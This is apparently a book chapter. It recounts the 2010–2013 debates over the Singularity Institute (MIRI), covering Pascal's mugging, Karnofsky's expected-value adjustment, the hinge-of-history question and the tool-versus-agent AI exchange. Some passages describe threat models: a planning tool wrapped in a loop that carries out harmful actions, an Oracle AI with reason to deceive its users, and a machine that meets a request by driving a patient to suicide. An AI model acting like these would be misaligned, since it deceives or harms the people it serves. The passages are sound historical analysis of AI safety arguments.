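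The Muggle is right by his own rule. To raise his probability from its prior to 50 per cent, he would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, each doubling the odds. If his eyes deliver a million bits a second, he receives only about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits in a century.

A few days later, a colleague shows the Muggle simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. If the equations are true, humanity's descendants could create a googolplex of people, which would give the people alive today enormous influence. The Muggle therefore concludes that the equations must be false. This is a strong objection to a strict penalty, because a rule for dealing with con men should not override astronomical evidence.

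Hanson's version, with updating, handles the portal better. If seeing it favors the mugger's story by a likelihood ratio of a billion, the offer is worth about a billion expected lives, and the Muggle should pay. Yudkowsky found this a little too clever, since the Muggle pays while still almost certain that the mugger is lying. He thought a sensible person who saw the sky open would decide that the original prior was wrong and replace it. He allowed this only for evidence that has actually appeared, so that a mugger can't get money by asking people to imagine it. He still considered the general problem unsolved.

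Yudkowsky thought none of this weakened the case for work on AI, because the numbers involved are so much smaller. He used 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms within reach, as a stand-in for the centuries of life that the future might hold. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of the few who decide the fate of all that life is then around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming it takes enough evidence to double the odds 226 times. Yudkowsky thought we get that much just by looking around the room, because in such a universe almost nobody except an early human has experiences like ours.

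He then asked how special a person would have to be among early humans. If 10,000 people in history make a major contribution to a project that saves the future, they are one in ten million of the 10¹¹ early humans. Nearly all the improbability therefore comes from being an early human at all, and his critics did not doubt that they were early humans themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts that humanity has an enormous future but finds it incredible that one person should matter to it.

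This argument is weaker against someone who doubts that the future will be enormous. Suppose one theory says humanity dies out after 10¹¹ people, and another says 10⁸⁰ lives follow. If you count yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, you should expect to have an early human's evidence on the first theory, but having it is almost impossible on the second. The evidence that was supposed to establish our importance then favours early extinction by a factor of about 10⁶⁹. This is the Doomsday Argument, which had made Aaronson wary of the Singularity, and a commenter had warned in 2007 that Hanson's adjustment leads to it. You can avoid the conclusion by giving larger worlds a higher prior because they contain more people you might have been, but philosophers dispute that step too.

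The remaining factor of ten million also matters more to a donor than Yudkowsky allowed. He wrote that the experience of clicking the button on a charity's donation page already identifies someone as one of the 10,000. But that experience only separates donors from everyone else, without showing whether their charity will reduce the danger or achieve nothing, and the claim about the organisation depends on that distinction.

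### When a small chance is worth taking

Yudkowsky regretted that people had started to call any charitable appeal with high stakes a Pascal's mugging. High stakes do not make a probability low, and he did not think the danger from AI was improbable. For a donor, however, the relevant probability is the chance that a donation changes the outcome. In one later thought experiment, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The offer is still a mugging even though the chance of hell is 50 per cent, because giving up your wallet is very unlikely to affect the coin.

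A small chance of making a difference can be an excellent reason to act. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of aviation, where a pilot who skips one briefing will probably be fine, yet most people admire pilots who practise for emergencies they will never meet. Building collapses may be as rare as one per million structures per year because engineers take precautions. If, hypothetically, 10,000 researchers together made extinction one percentage point less likely, each would account on average for a one-in-a-million reduction, which a safety engineer would not find unusual.

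Engineers, however, have investigated many crashes and collapses and know which precautions work. Nobody had similar evidence about how to prevent extinction. Someone who estimated that a donation had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it could not rule out that the chance was one in a trillion, or that the money would make things worse.

A mugger can also make his case without claiming magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny but real chance that an everyday act could affect it. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic then has to explain why AI research deserves the money more than the stranger does. The obvious explanation is that the estimate for research has better support, but a plain expected value calculation doesn't take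 that into account.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky had proposed a way to give credit for it in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing against donors who multiplied several rough guesses and acted on the result, as long as the guesses seemed as likely to be too low as too high. He wrote that such a donor would let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit if a wild guess suggested that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

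His clearest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews that average five stars and one with 200 reviews that average 4.75. Most people would trust the 200 reviews. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. By that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

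For charities, Karnofsky used a prior instead of imaginary reviews. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. Suppose the values of the things one could do with the money follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero. Suppose the error in the estimate follows a bell curve too. The best guess at the true value is then

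estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance),

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. With a prior standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 shrinks as follows.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value of an estimate of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

Karnofsky assumed that the error in a mugger's claim is as large as the claim itself. An estimate of X then shrinks to X / (X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. Larger promises are therefore worth less. GiveWell found this intuitive because a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm a hundred.

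This result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes extreme values extraordinarily rare. Among seven billion people, we would expect nobody to be more than about 6.3 standard deviations above the average. The prior probability that an action is worth 100 would be below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, whereas the leverage penalty would put the chance of being decisive for 100 people at about one in 100. If Karnofsky's model were taken literally, practically no evidence could persuade its user of even quite modest claims. But some people do a hundred times as much good as others, and Stanislav Petrov may have done far more than that when he dismissed the false alarm of 1983.

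Karnofsky noted that the same method works on a logarithmic scale, which allows for rare but enormous successes. Suppose a typical good deed is worth 1, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and someone estimates a project's value at a million, with an error whose standard deviation is a factor of 100. In powers of ten, the estimate is 6, the prior variance is 1 and the error variance is 4, so the adjusted figure is 6 × 1/5 = 1.2. That corresponds to a median of about 16 typical good deeds and an average of about 130, which is higher because a few possible outcomes are far better than the rest.

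Raising the estimate to a trillion, with the same proportional error, raises the middle value to about 250. Bigger claims now count for more, so the argument no longer neatly disposes of the mugger. But the discount is still drastic, since an estimate of a million falls to 16 or 130. Karnofsky's warning about rough estimates therefore holds without the bell curve, and he told his critics that his main point had never depended on it. He also said he trusted his intuitions more than the formal model.

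One of those intuitions was that if donors follow the highest estimate, a charity does best to say that it works on the most valuable problem in the world and to disclose nothing that might lower the estimate. Donors therefore had good reason to demand evidence from the institute, even if its estimates were honest.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal tells a friend that he gave the mugger his wallet, and the friend advises him to allow for mistakes in his calculations of expected utility. They then examine how far this would protect him next time. In Karnofsky's model, it protects him only if he expects to make larger mistakes when the mugger promises more.

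In 2013 Karnofsky agreed with a critic that his adjustment does not rule out charities that work on existential risk. He thought it did rule out a charity that had no strong argument that it could make an impact and relied instead on the size of the stakes. The adjustment therefore doesn't refute the claim that existential risk is important, but an organisation working on it still needs a strong argument that it can help.

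### Are we living at the hinge of history?

A similar suspicion applies to claims about whole periods. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history." He gave little argument for it. MacAskill (2020) tested the claim in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* and concluded that it is quite unlikely to be true.

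MacAskill identified two views that might support the claim that the present is an unusually influential time. On the "time of perils" view, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom or the settlements on other planets that would make it safe. On the "value lock-in" view, which he associates mainly with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, people will soon invent a technology, most likely superhuman AI, that lets whoever controls it make their values permanent.

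MacAskill defined the influence of a time as the expected good that one unit of resources can do if someone spends it then rather than investing it. He chose this definition because it bears on whether donors should give now or invest and give later. At a real return of 5 per cent, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the money's share of that economy also grows about sevenfold. A donor who cares about the distant future should therefore wait, unless present opportunities are unusually good.

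The case against this being the hinge of history resembles the leverage penalty. If civilisation lasts a billion years, only one of its ten million centuries can be the most influential. Someone who treats this century as a random draw should start with a one in ten million probability that it is the one. MacAskill also argues that earlier generations could do less good than ours with the same resources. If that trend continues, later generations, with better scientific and moral knowledge, will be able to do more.

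Toby Ord, whose 2020 book sets out the time-of-perils view, had objected to the random draw when MacAskill posted an early version online in 2019. The order of the centuries matters, because people can prevent an extinction or shape a lock-in only if they live before it. The early centuries are therefore more likely to be influential than the millions that may follow.

One way to allow for this is Laplace's rule of succession. Under the rule, if something has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Our species has existed for roughly 3,000 centuries without a lock-in or an extinction, so the chance of one in the next century would be about one in 3,000, which is more than 3,000 times the figure from the random draw. But starting the count with the first nuclear weapons, eight decades ago, would give about one in ten for the next decade alone. The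 result depends mostly on the choice of starting point, just as the argument over Yudkowsky depended mostly on the choice of reference class.

Evidence can also overcome the low starting probability, as it did with the printing machine. We live on a single planet and have only recently acquired the means to destroy ourselves. If no more than a hundred of the ten million centuries will share those features, noticing them raises the probability from one in ten million to one in a hundred. MacAskill accepted that there are strong arguments that this century is unusually influential, but denied that they are strong enough to make it likely to be the most influential of all.

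Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, rejected both of MacAskill's arguments and objected that his definition of influence leaves important ambiguities unresolved. The definition affects which times count as influential. In one of MacAskill's examples, a hunter-gatherer has a chance to shape the entire human future but no way of knowing it. The time is pivotal, but by MacAskill's definition it is not influential, because nobody could turn resources into expected good. The years before superhuman AI might be like that. The first such machine could determine the entire future, and people in 2010 might still have had no idea which research would help.

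Not everyone who lives in an influential time is influential. MacAskill observes that a farmer in the Central African Republic cannot reach the opportunities that might safeguard the long-run future, so he proposes to rate the influence of particular people at particular times. An argument that this century is the hinge would therefore not show whether the institute's staff or donors were among the people who could affect the long-run future.

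MacAskill's framework also answers Karnofsky's complaint that people who follow expected value have no reason to fund sceptical investigation. If a decision is worth 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and new evidence would raise the chance of getting it right from 60 to 80 per cent, the evidence is worth up to 0.2. By the same reasoning, it can be worth passing the money to someone in the future who will know more.

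The institute's supporters answered the advice to wait by arguing that a lock-in would make later money useless. But a 50 per cent chance that AI settles the future within 200 years only halves the expected growth of the investment, from 17,000-fold to 8,500-fold, or from seven to three and a half times as a share of the world economy. Spending now is better only if a dollar does correspondingly more good today than it would in 200 years if no lock-in had occurred. That could be true even if some other century is the most influential.

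The choice between direct spending and investment was also less stark for the institute than for an ordinary charity. MacAskill counts trying to increase the number of altruists as investment, so Yudkowsky's years of writing the Sequences were partly investment. His research on Friendly AI was direct spending, and its value depended much more on whether the decisive time was near.

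## GiveWell's assessment and the institute's replies

GiveWell was the only professional charity assessor to examine at length what the Singularity Institute had done. It was known for recommending a few charities, mostly in global health, whose results it could check. The institute had no results of that kind, so Karnofsky had to judge its arguments and staff instead.

### The demand for accountability

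Multifoliaterose ended his run of critical posts in August 2010 with *Transparency and Accountability* (2010). He started from Hanson's view that people's real goals often differ from the ones they state and believe they have. He argued that it is easier to fool oneself than others, so a charity should let outsiders check its work, and donors should assume the worst about one that doesn't. He advised them to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account whose recipients the donor can choose later, until a more open organisation working on existential risk appeared. He also wanted the institute to publish a list of its mistakes, as GiveWell did.

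Yudkowsky answered that he had difficulty taking this seriously, and challenged multifoliaterose to say what "the worst" was and to bet on it. A monthly donor wrote that this comment had done more than anything else to persuade him to stop giving. Yudkowsky later wrote that such arguments made him tired and that people kept raising the standard they held him to. Another reader said this reply had raised his confidence in the institute. The monthly donor explained that his faith in the institute rested almost entirely on his impression of its members. Supporters had very little other evidence, so they were judging the institute by the tone of its founder's comments.

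One defender pointed out that a charity treating tuberculosis can count the cases it prevents, but nobody could have measured the Manhattan Project in "cities destroyed per year" while it was under way. That is a good reason not to demand final results from a research group, but the group should still show its plans, spending and intermediate findings, which outsiders can examine long before the work is finished.

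Multifoliaterose then promised the institute $2,000 if GiveWell gave it two stars within a year. Someone from the institute replied that the staff wanted GiveWell's approval, but that GiveWell did not know how to evaluate work on existential risk objectively, and added, "For that matter, neither do we, at least not directly."

### Hold or sell

By then GiveWell had declined to recommend the institute. In the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky complained that most arguments for giving to existential risk charities would sound equally good whatever the facts were and whoever was doing the work. He thought projects with visible results in the short or medium term were more likely to succeed, because people could use the results to correct mistakes.

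When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, they had no immediate plans for more money, so he asked the narrower question of whether existing donors should keep giving (a "hold") or stop (a "sell"). He suggested that people with rare insight into general AI should be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation. According to his notes, the staff answered that publishing widely applicable knowledge about AI might help someone build an unsafe machine first. They added that Yudkowsky had once been designing a programming language, Flare, which might have impressed people, but had dropped it when he decided it was the wrong problem.

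Both explanations may be true, but a group with no achievements could give them too, so they don't help an outsider judge the institute. Karnofsky said he understood and would wait for the achievements.

The staff also named a supporter Karnofsky had not known about, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found none. Karnofsky said that talking with Tallinn might change his mind.

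### The conversation with Tallinn

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011 and continued by email into June. In the published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), they agreed that AI could be extremely dangerous but disagreed about whether anyone could usefully prepare for it. Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) at 10 per cent or more. He compared himself to a terminally ill patient, who looks for a cure even if the time is not ideal. Karnofsky thought developing safety tools so early was like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use.

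Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who joined the call, doubted the comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look so different from what people expected that trying to defuse it would set it off. Karnofsky added that someone who knows nothing about bombs may have no useful ideas for the bomb squad.

In the emails, Karnofsky described a kind of machine that he thought the institute had overlooked. Like Google Maps, it would take a goal from the user, predict the results of many possible actions, and display the best plan without carrying it out. Tallinn objected that such a machine would be unstable, because a programmer could easily add a loop that repeatedly queried it for the best action and performed that action. In his example, the loop queried the machine for which packets of data to send over the Internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

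Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be enormously dangerous, but because its owner could ask it how to take over the world. He argued that a greedy owner would have no use for research on Friendliness, and that a well-meaning one who accepted oversight by other people would be safe without it. Tallinn replied that the institute's work was to think through such cases, so anyone who valued their exchange should value the institute. Karnofsky valued such discussions, but thought the institute had picked "a particularly unhelpful subset" of them.

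### Could experts certify a Friendly AI?

A year later, in May 2012, Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell still did not recommend the institute. He no longer believed that his doubts were a layman's misunderstandings, because after long discussions with supporters and a lot of reading he had found no clear answer to any of his three main objections.

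The first was that even success as the institute defined it would probably end in disaster. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a machine far more intelligent than people, had a formal argument that the machine's goals were Friendly, and had got 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check that argument. He put the probability that switching the machine on would still lead to a catastrophe at more than 90 per cent.

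Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong user, who had pointed out that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still publish security proofs that contain errors or rest on a faulty definition of "secure". Karnofsky thought Friendliness could fail in more ways than that. A machine might have the right goals but a wrong picture of the world, and nobody might notice until it had already made large changes. In his experience, complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

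Yudkowsky replied in June. He agreed that the problem was hard, but asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 capable people would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so. He also said he had never claimed that a proof would guarantee safety. In his view, a project had a chance if it could prove that a machine would keep its goals when it rewrote itself, and was sure to fail without such a proof.

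This is a fair challenge to the 90 per cent figure, for which Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument. But Yudkowsky also wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and faced no penalty for wrong guesses, and Karnofsky's objection was that a wrong guess would be final.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, gave a different answer in July. He agreed that Friendliness is difficult and added further reasons, such as that a machine's values might change when it revised its ideas about what the world is made of. But he said that the first objection "punts to" the second, because the difficulty of Friendliness is a reason to avoid the institute's approach only if there is a safer one. If someone is going to launch a superhuman agent anyway, he argued, research that cuts the chance of disaster from nearly 100 per cent to 90 is extremely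 valuable.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought an AI could be built as a tool instead of an agent. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, but an agent then performs that action, while a tool shows it to the user with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, he argued, they can always build the tool. People could then use it to study safety, and it might help them so much that all earlier theory became obsolete.

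Karnofsky distinguished this from an "Oracle AI", which the institute had discussed. He understood an Oracle to be an agent that people keep confined, or one whose goal is to answer questions. Either might have a reason to deceive its users. A tool would have no goal of its own, and Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software worked that way. He was troubled that the institute seemed to assume a superhuman AI would be an agent. He argued that by preparing the way for powerful agents, it was promoting a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development. He expected the institute's work to have no effect, but thought that if it did have one, it would make extinction more likely.

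Yudkowsky's reply dealt mainly with the calculation, the step that Karnofsky considered harmless. A program can't examine every possible action. Even Google Maps uses shortcuts to find a good route without checking them all. Harder problems take research. It took fifteen years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A machine that did better than humanity at such tasks would have to invent methods and write its own programs before it reported anything.

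The report is a problem too. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence that it predicts will produce a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check the prediction and have to trust it. If the designers tell it to choose plans that people will understand or approve of, they have given it a goal that concerns the user's mind. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine reports, with great confidence, that he will soon die of it. He kills himself in despair, which meets his request because the disease is gone and he paid nothing for treatment.

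Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally leaves the decision to a person. Cars apply stability control without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they interact with.

These are good answers to the idea that a tool would be simple to build and safe to use. They are less effective against Karnofsky's actual claim that tools are dangerous but much safer than agents. Yudkowsky left open whether a machine that only made plans might be the best choice. He concluded that choosing between designs takes specialists, who would need nearly the same skills for either kind of machine. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that someone who predicts sales for an orange company could not do the same for a banana company. This is a strong argument for having specialists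 in AI safety, but it doesn't show that the institute employed the right ones.

Yudkowsky answered the charge of neglect by saying that nearly everyone had a favourite solution and thought it obvious, so the institute could not have rebutted every proposal in advance. Kurzweil, for instance, wanted to merge people with machines, and the leading AI textbook discussed the danger for three and a half pages without mentioning tools. But Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's essay and had already conceded that the institute had not answered the point in clear writing.

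The two men then discussed a more exact example, AIXI, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Karnofsky proposed a version that would report its conclusions instead of acting on them. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, as strings of ones and zeros, by combining a vast number of programs. Nobody would know what any of those programs represented, he argued, so AIXI could not report the consequences that people care about. Karnofsky answered that ordinary programmers deal with such difficulties all the time by building good displays. Yudkowsky replied that the program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings blended 107 algorithms, and that it would be hard to work out why it made any given prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of finding out.

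By this point Karnofsky and the institute disagreed about whether existing software is any guide to superhuman AI. Karnofsky had asked for the institute's answer, but it hadn't convinced him.

### Who would use the theory?

Several readers thought that Karnofsky had misread the institute, which did not oppose tools but expected somebody to build an agent regardless of its advice. A programmer who wants power, or fears a rival, has a reason to let the machine act for itself. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection. He thought that someone reckless enough to launch a superhuman agent in a race would be unlikely to slow down and apply the institute's theory, so it would make more sense to work on stopping such people.

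When a reader asked about banning dangerous research, Muehlhauser answered that nuclear weapons need rare materials and heavy equipment, which inspectors can track, whereas AI research needs a few computers. An inspector would also have to recognise dangerous code before anyone had seen any. His reply makes a ban look difficult, but it doesn't explain why a reckless builder would adopt a safety theory voluntarily. The theory would help most if careful builders were ahead of reckless ones and lacked only the knowledge to finish safely.

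### How specific was the scenario?

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario relied on more assumptions than it seemed to. He argued that the theory of Friendliness would matter most if a general AI arrived in one sudden jump. He expected specialised programs to improve first, and to change the world or people's understanding of AI so much that earlier theory became useless. He also doubted that builders would treat intelligence and friendliness as separate things. The makers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, judged its intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, so a successful program already did what people wanted. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

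Muehlhauser replied that the scenario needed far fewer assumptions than it appeared to, and that the institute's strategy did not depend on a sudden takeoff. For example, he said, people might have so much spare computing power when they learned to build AI that they could run huge numbers of AIs at once. One reader was relieved, because he had always thought a sudden takeoff unlikely. Another objected that Muehlhauser had addressed only some of the assumptions, leaving out others such as whether one machine would dominate and whether a small non-profit could afford to build the first one. As with Yudkowsky's answer to XiXiDu, having several routes to danger makes the danger more likely, but it does not make any one theory more useful against all of them.

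Even on Karnofsky's two figures, the institute's work could be worth funding. If the theory has up to a 10 per cent chance of being relevant, and up to a 10 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe when it is, it could lower the risk by as much as one percentage point. In 2010 Karnofsky had written that cutting the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 per cent was worth a lot of investment. He gave only upper limits, so the true benefit might be far smaller, and the institute would deserve credit for only part of it. Still, low odds of success were not enough to rule out a donation without his argument that the work might do harm or his doubts about the people doing it.

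### Tests of the organisation

Karnofsky admitted that judging the staff might seem personal, but he thought it was unavoidable because the institute was not repeating something that had worked before. He praised the staff's sincerity and said he greatly enjoyed Yudkowsky's writing.

One of Karnofsky's tests was whether impressive people endorsed the institute's views. Supporters had named Thiel and Kurzweil, but after watching both men speak at the Summit, he suspected that they disagreed with the institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety would come from transparency and strong institutions. Either might have been giving money to support the conference. Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, was a better example of an endorser. According to Tallinn, Looks told an Oxford conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even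 if it's annoying to admit that he's right!" That supports Yudkowsky's warnings, but not necessarily his theory or his team.

Karnofsky also looked for ways the institute could find out it was failing. A company that makes bad products loses customers, but a charity can go on for years without any such signal. The institute's new strategic plan set few measurable goals beyond tasks such as redesigning its website. The institute seemed to him to prefer talking to people who already liked its ideas. Its staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books, and it had produced few publications on Friendliness in a decade.

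He was most sceptical of the belief that the staff and their supporters were unusually rational. He had read most of the Sequences and agreed with nearly all of what he read, but he didn't think they showed that their author was rational, any more than enjoyable essays about basketball show that the writer can play. The evidence he wanted was successful businesses, major prizes, clear innovations, or wealth and power. He also thought the belief did harm, because people who consider themselves more rational than their critics can blame every rejection on the critics' shortcomings, and so have no reason to improve their arguments.

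A reader objected that rationality means achieving one's own goals, not society's. This is a fair objection to using wealth as a test of rationality, since a person who wants only to prove theorems may be both rational and poor. But the institute wanted money, able recruits and the attention of AI researchers, and by its own account it was short of all three.

### "Even an infinitesimal chance"

Supporters often told Karnofsky that with so much at stake, even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and cited the statistical adjustment he had published in 2011.

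Karnofsky had explained what he meant more simply in 2010, when the philosopher Nick Beckstead challenged him under the GiveWell post. Beckstead observed that a voter in some American swing states has about one chance in ten million of deciding a presidential election, and that nobody calls voting a mugging. He thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Karnofsky answered that small probabilities did not bother him, and that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had confidence in the figure. He objected to cases in which he knew only that something seemed very unlikely and his mind was not precise enough to assign it a suitably low probability.

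Beckstead replied that a person can often give a minimum probability without giving an exact one. He had no idea how likely the copper market was to do very well in thirty years, but he was sure the chance was at least one in a thousand. Karnofsky said that he could not comfortably give any minimum for the institute's success. His position is hard to defend if he meant that he might rationally hold a probability as low as one divided by 3↑↑↑↑3, since he had no evidence that could justify such certainty. It is easier to defend if success means doing more good than harm, because a project with at least one chance in a million of helping may still be a bad use of money if it has a larger chance of making things worse.

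The institute's leaders did not use the Pascal's mugging argument themselves. In 2011 the staff had told Karnofsky that other people might invoke it on their behalf "but we don't". Both sides therefore agreed that the institute had to show it was good at its work.

Karnofsky also rejected the more modest argument, which Rain had made to XiXiDu, that a donor who cares about a cause should support the only group working on it. He gave nearly the same advice as multifoliaterose, that donors could put money into a fund reserved for existential risk and wait. He thought this would help the institute's mission more than donating to the institute, because it would give the staff a reason to improve. He considered the reduction of existential risk a promising cause and planned to investigate it further.

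Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether Karnofsky had told them anything new. In the thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, one called his verdict on the organisation "Harsh but true". Another thought the same complaints had long circulated on the forum and would persuade nobody. A third replied that he had often heard there that people should donate, and that the critique had greatly persuaded him. In *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden's advice*, the original poster had last given to a malaria charity on GiveWell's recommendation and already leaned towards doing so again, because its benefits were much clearer.

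### Nonprofits for Dummies

Before publication, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about the organisation's past competence, or mistaken but not yet clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted this strongly in the institute's favour. In a long comment, Muehlhauser then listed changes since September 2011, when the institute hired him as a researcher and Louie Helm as director of development. He became executive director that November. The table gives the main changes he claimed.

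| | Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Management | No strategic plan; little supervision of staff or projects | A plan approved by the board; the director met regularly with each member of staff |
| Money | The institute ignored its accountant's recommendations and was slow to notice a large theft | Three or four people regularly checked consolidated accounts; the search for a bookkeeper had begun |
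| Reporting | Very little news for supporters | Monthly progress reports and public question-and-answer sessions |
| Research | Very few peer-reviewed papers; no list of open problems | More peer-reviewed papers due in 2012 than in all earlier years together; a list of problems with references |
| Explanation | More than a million words of the Sequences, or one academic chapter | *Facing the Singularity*, a plain-language introduction in several languages |

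Muehlhauser claimed only that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function", not that this made it impressive. Yudkowsky commented that the improvements could not have happened without more money than the institute used to have. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that the list of research problems had taken him 16 hours and that most of the other changes had cost little. He said he had no management experience and had read what experts advised, consulted people who had solved the same problems, and done what they said. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that much of what he had introduced came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that the problem for eleven years had been "a gap in general rationality".

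This admission was more damaging than anything in Karnofsky's essay because the institute taught rationality. Yudkowsky answered that he had known he could not run an organisation and had kept looking for someone who could. A volunteer with Wikimedia, the charity behind Wikipedia, said that many young charities take years to learn the same obvious lessons. If so, the institute's staff were no worse than other founders, but Karnofsky had asked for evidence that they were better.

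Karnofsky had called the 2009 theft a major failure of hiring or internal controls, because it equalled about 22 per cent of that year's budget. The institute had by now obtained court judgments to recover much of the money. Yudkowsky said that the board had expected donors to punish it for reporting the theft but had reported it anyway, partly because it owed them honesty. The institute had explained the theft and tightened its controls, but donors still had no independent check because no outside accountant had audited the books. The books were not yet in good enough order for an audit, and Muehlhauser said that fixing this would take more donations.

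Muehlhauser also agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague. He wrote that if someone founded a more effective organisation that was just as flexible, the institute should probably close and send its donors there. Until then, he thought it easier to reform the institute than to replace it. He saw the Singularity Institute as a complement to Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which had more academic prestige but less freedom to try unusual things, such as Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. Karnofsky replied that the broader the Singularity Institute's mission was, the more impressive its team had to be. A small group working on one mathematical problem has few competitors, but a group that also hopes to spread rationality and build a movement should expect to be compared with everyone else who does those things.

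Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies, and the institute submitted 13,940. Some sceptics who read Muehlhauser's reply summed it up as "yes we are bad but we will improve". That summary is roughly right about the organisation, but not about tool AI. The reforms addressed the complaints about management and donor reporting. They did much less to meet the request for endorsements and outside tests, and nothing in the table shows unusual rationality.

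Over the next year the institute moved closer to the narrow mission. The staff had already begun moving rationality training into a separate group, the Center for Applied Rationality, and after selling the Summit the institute concentrated on research under its new name, MIRI. It also began holding research workshops. One in November 2012 led to a theory for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, which a researcher was still developing when Karnofsky met the staff again in October 2013. He had found the institute lacking in this kind of technical work, but judging its quality would take mathematicians.

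The research agenda took longer. In July 2012 a reader was unsettled that the institute still spoke of being at an early stage after more than a decade, and Muehlhauser promised that Yudkowsky would soon describe the open problems in Friendly AI. By June 2013 Yudkowsky had reached the second instalment of that description. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the notes of the October meeting, he says his next task is to describe "a bunch of open problems" as quickly as possible, perhaps in a first draft on Facebook.

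## How the judgments looked later

Two technically trained sceptics from Stanford joined Karnofsky and the institute's staff at the October 2013 meeting: Dario Amodei, then a biophysics researcher, and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student. MIRI (2014) published a list of the participants' disagreements, which all five approved. Some of these were about what AI would be like and how people would react to warnings about it, so later events help show who was right.

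### The disagreements of 2013

Steinhardt thought that logical methods were unlikely to lead to human-level AI and that statistical methods could be very reliable. Progress has since come from machine learning with huge amounts of data and computing power, so he was right about which methods would advance. Muehlhauser had expected much the same. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he guesses that the easiest route to general AI is "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms".

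Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky thought that a safe machine would need a different design from the start, and the success of machine learning doesn't refute that view. Yudkowsky argued that a machine's circumstances change when it becomes far more intelligent than people. Ten thousand successful trials in a simulation are good evidence about the next trial there, but much weaker evidence about the first trial in the real world.

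Steinhardt and Amodei also expected that people could examine the inside of a question-answering machine fairly easily, while Yudkowsky expected programs to start out opaque and become only partly transparent. Later experience with machine learning favoured Yudkowsky's view. Steinhardt thought that AIs below human level would not hugely affect the development of later ones. By 2026 such AIs were doing part of the work of AI research, although Cunningham and colleagues doubted that the process could yet sustain itself.

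Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about how people would react. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to get people to act on safety, but Yudkowsky thought it hard. Steinhardt and Amodei believed that academics could start work on a problem from a description in English, whereas Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve at least half of it before handing over the rest. The following year, Bostrom made the case in ordinary prose in *Superintelligence*, and a leading AI researcher agreed with part of it.

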